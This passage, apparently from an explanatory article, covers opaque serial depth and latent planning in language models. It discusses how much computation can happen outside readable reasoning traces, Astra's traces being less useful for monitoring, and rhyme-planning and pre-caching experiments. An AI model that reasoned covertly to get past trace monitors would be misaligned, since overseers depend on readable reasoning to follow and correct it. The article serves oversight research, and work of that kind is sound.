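The result depends on which points count as readable. Each refinement step in DiffusionGemma passes the next one a draft of the text and a list of numbers for every position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives an upper bound of 608,016 if people cannot read what passes between the steps, and 23,571 if they can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model, which is 21,235.

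The larger ratio assumes 48 steps, the maximum. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make it roughly 7 to 10 times as deep as the ordinary model.

To find out which ratio is more appropriate, the researchers replaced each list of numbers with a mixture of a few likely tokens. Eight tokens per position were enough to preserve the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. Most tokens above a small probability threshold were the final token at that position or a neighboring one, or a word of similar meaning. So the lower ratio seems appropriate for this model. The researchers warn that a model with a different design or more reinforcement learning could pass on information that is much harder to read.

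*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a 2026 paper from Redwood Research, proposes a fixed rule instead of a separate judgment for each model. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, including code and images. Developers must not have added new symbols or lists of numbers to the model's output since then, or changed the model so that it uses the text to encode another kind of data. For a standard model, the depth is then approximately

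L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling d adds only 320 to this, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000. A model would be much deeper if it reasoned by feeding its hidden state back into itself instead of writing tokens. With 100 such steps, the 80-layer model would reach a depth of 688,000. Looping through the same layers multiplies depth similarly.

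Developers can calculate this figure before they train a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But a trace that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow the trace.

OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood points out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Astra's traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth might be one reason, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

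### Capacity and use

An upper bound on opaque serial depth can rule out some hidden computation. If a task required a chain of 20,000 dependent operations, a model with an opaque serial depth of 6,880 could not have done it without writing out intermediate steps. The bound is hard to apply because nobody knows the shortest chain for most tasks that people care about.

The bound is not evidence that a model uses its full depth. A network with random weights has the same calculated depth as a trained one, although it can't reason at all. The operations counted are also very small. Each layer in the 80-layer example accounts for 86 of them, mostly rounds of addition, while a reasoning step such as getting from Dallas to Texas may take several layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used the deeper layers more for harder problems.

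Time horizons come closer to evidence of use, since a model that answers correctly must have done something to reach the answer. But the tests that measure them require the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model that can solve a three-minute question under that restriction may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, and Ward and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that current models hide reasoning. To show that a model left reasoning out of a particular response, researchers would have to find the missing step inside the network and change it, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler.

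### Planning a rhyme

In the cases so far, the hidden work contributed to the answer that came next, but a forward pass can also prepare for words that come much later. The best-known example is the rhyme planning that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

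The model had candidate rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the final word.

In another test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. It often rearranged the whole line to make the word fit. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

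No timing record would reveal any of this, because the plan adds no tokens.

### Preparing for later tokens

Finding information about a later word does not prove that the model prepared for it. A model that has just written "grab it" might represent the sound of those words because it helps with the next token, and the same information might also be useful for a rhyme later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this explanation the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative, pre-caching, is that the model computes something that does not help with the next token because it may help with later ones.

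Pre-caching can arise because, when a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation both at that token and at the earlier tokens that fed into it. Wu and colleagues switched off the adjustment to earlier tokens. This makes a model myopic, meaning that each forward pass is trained only to improve its own prediction. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must be important.

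They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small two-layer network received a random number x and a switch. It had to repeat x when the switch was off, and add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers when the switch was on. The network is too small to compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores the result.

The ordinary network learned to do this. When the switch was on 30 percent of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answered zero. Even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, and any given sine had only about a one in ten chance of ever being needed, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10.

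With real text, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights. That model is tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much today's models prepare.

### Paying in accuracy instead of time

A pass has a fixed number of layers and a fixed list of numbers for storing results. Any capacity the model uses to prepare "rabbit" is therefore unavailable for predicting the next word, which may make that prediction slightly worse.

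Wu and colleagues define a measure of this cost, the local myopia bonus. In words, it is

current prediction error − lowest error possible if each pass served only its own token

with the results from earlier passes left as they are. Suppose a model's average error is 2.00 bits per token, and retuning each pass to ignore the future would lower it to 1.97. The bonus is 0.03 bits, and that is the price the model pays at each token for helping with later ones.

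An outside observer could hardly measure this kind of preparation. A slightly poor prediction at a line break might mean that the model was preparing a rhyme, but the first word of a new line is hard to predict anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the model with a version of it that doesn't prepare rhymes, and only someone who can retrain the model can produce that version.

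Planning ahead may also require little extra computation. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) examined two models as they wrote lists of random samples. At each sample, the early and middle layers mostly carried information about the current item, and information about later items appeared only in the later layers. Once a model has settled on the current token, it could use its remaining layers to prepare for the next ones. However, Csordás and colleagues found that most later layers had almost no effect on later tokens, so the information may be present but have little effect on what the model writes next.

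### Tests of planning since 2025

Several groups have since set stricter conditions for calling something a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that an internal feature encode a particular later token and that changing the feature also affect the words before that token. The second condition excludes features that merely predict the later token.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a simple case of planning in Qwen-3 models. If a model is about to describe someone as an accountant, it must first write "an" rather than "a". In the models that could do this, features for "accountant" were active before the article and caused the model to choose "an". The ability increased with size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned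 far ahead.

Plans also tend to be short in other experiments. In the lists of random samples, the signal for later items fell sharply the further ahead they were. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find a path through a network of points encoded much more about later steps. This makes sense because a wrong first turn can ruin a route, whereas the next symbol in a grammar depends mainly on nearby symbols.

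The breadcrumbs hypothesis still has support for ordinary text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) estimated how much pre-caching contributed to the development of each feature in Gemma 2. The features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less than others to predictions of tokens up to five places ahead. This is compatible with the rhyme experiments, because most text doesn't constrain a word ten tokens ahead as a rhyme does. An average over ordinary text could therefore easily miss planning that happens mainly at the ends of lines.

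Rhymes remain the most popular test of planning, and the results depend on the method. *What's the plan?* (2026) looks for two signs: information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and words in the second line that lead up to that rhyme. The experiments changed the later rhyme in many models by adding a chosen pattern to their internal activity. This shows that those models can follow an inserted plan, which is easier than making their own.

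Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* distinguished more carefully between information a probe can read and information a model uses. They studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from another couplet to see whether the rhyme changed. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. In the other models, someone using the probe alone would have reported a plan at the line break that had no detectable effect on the rhyme.
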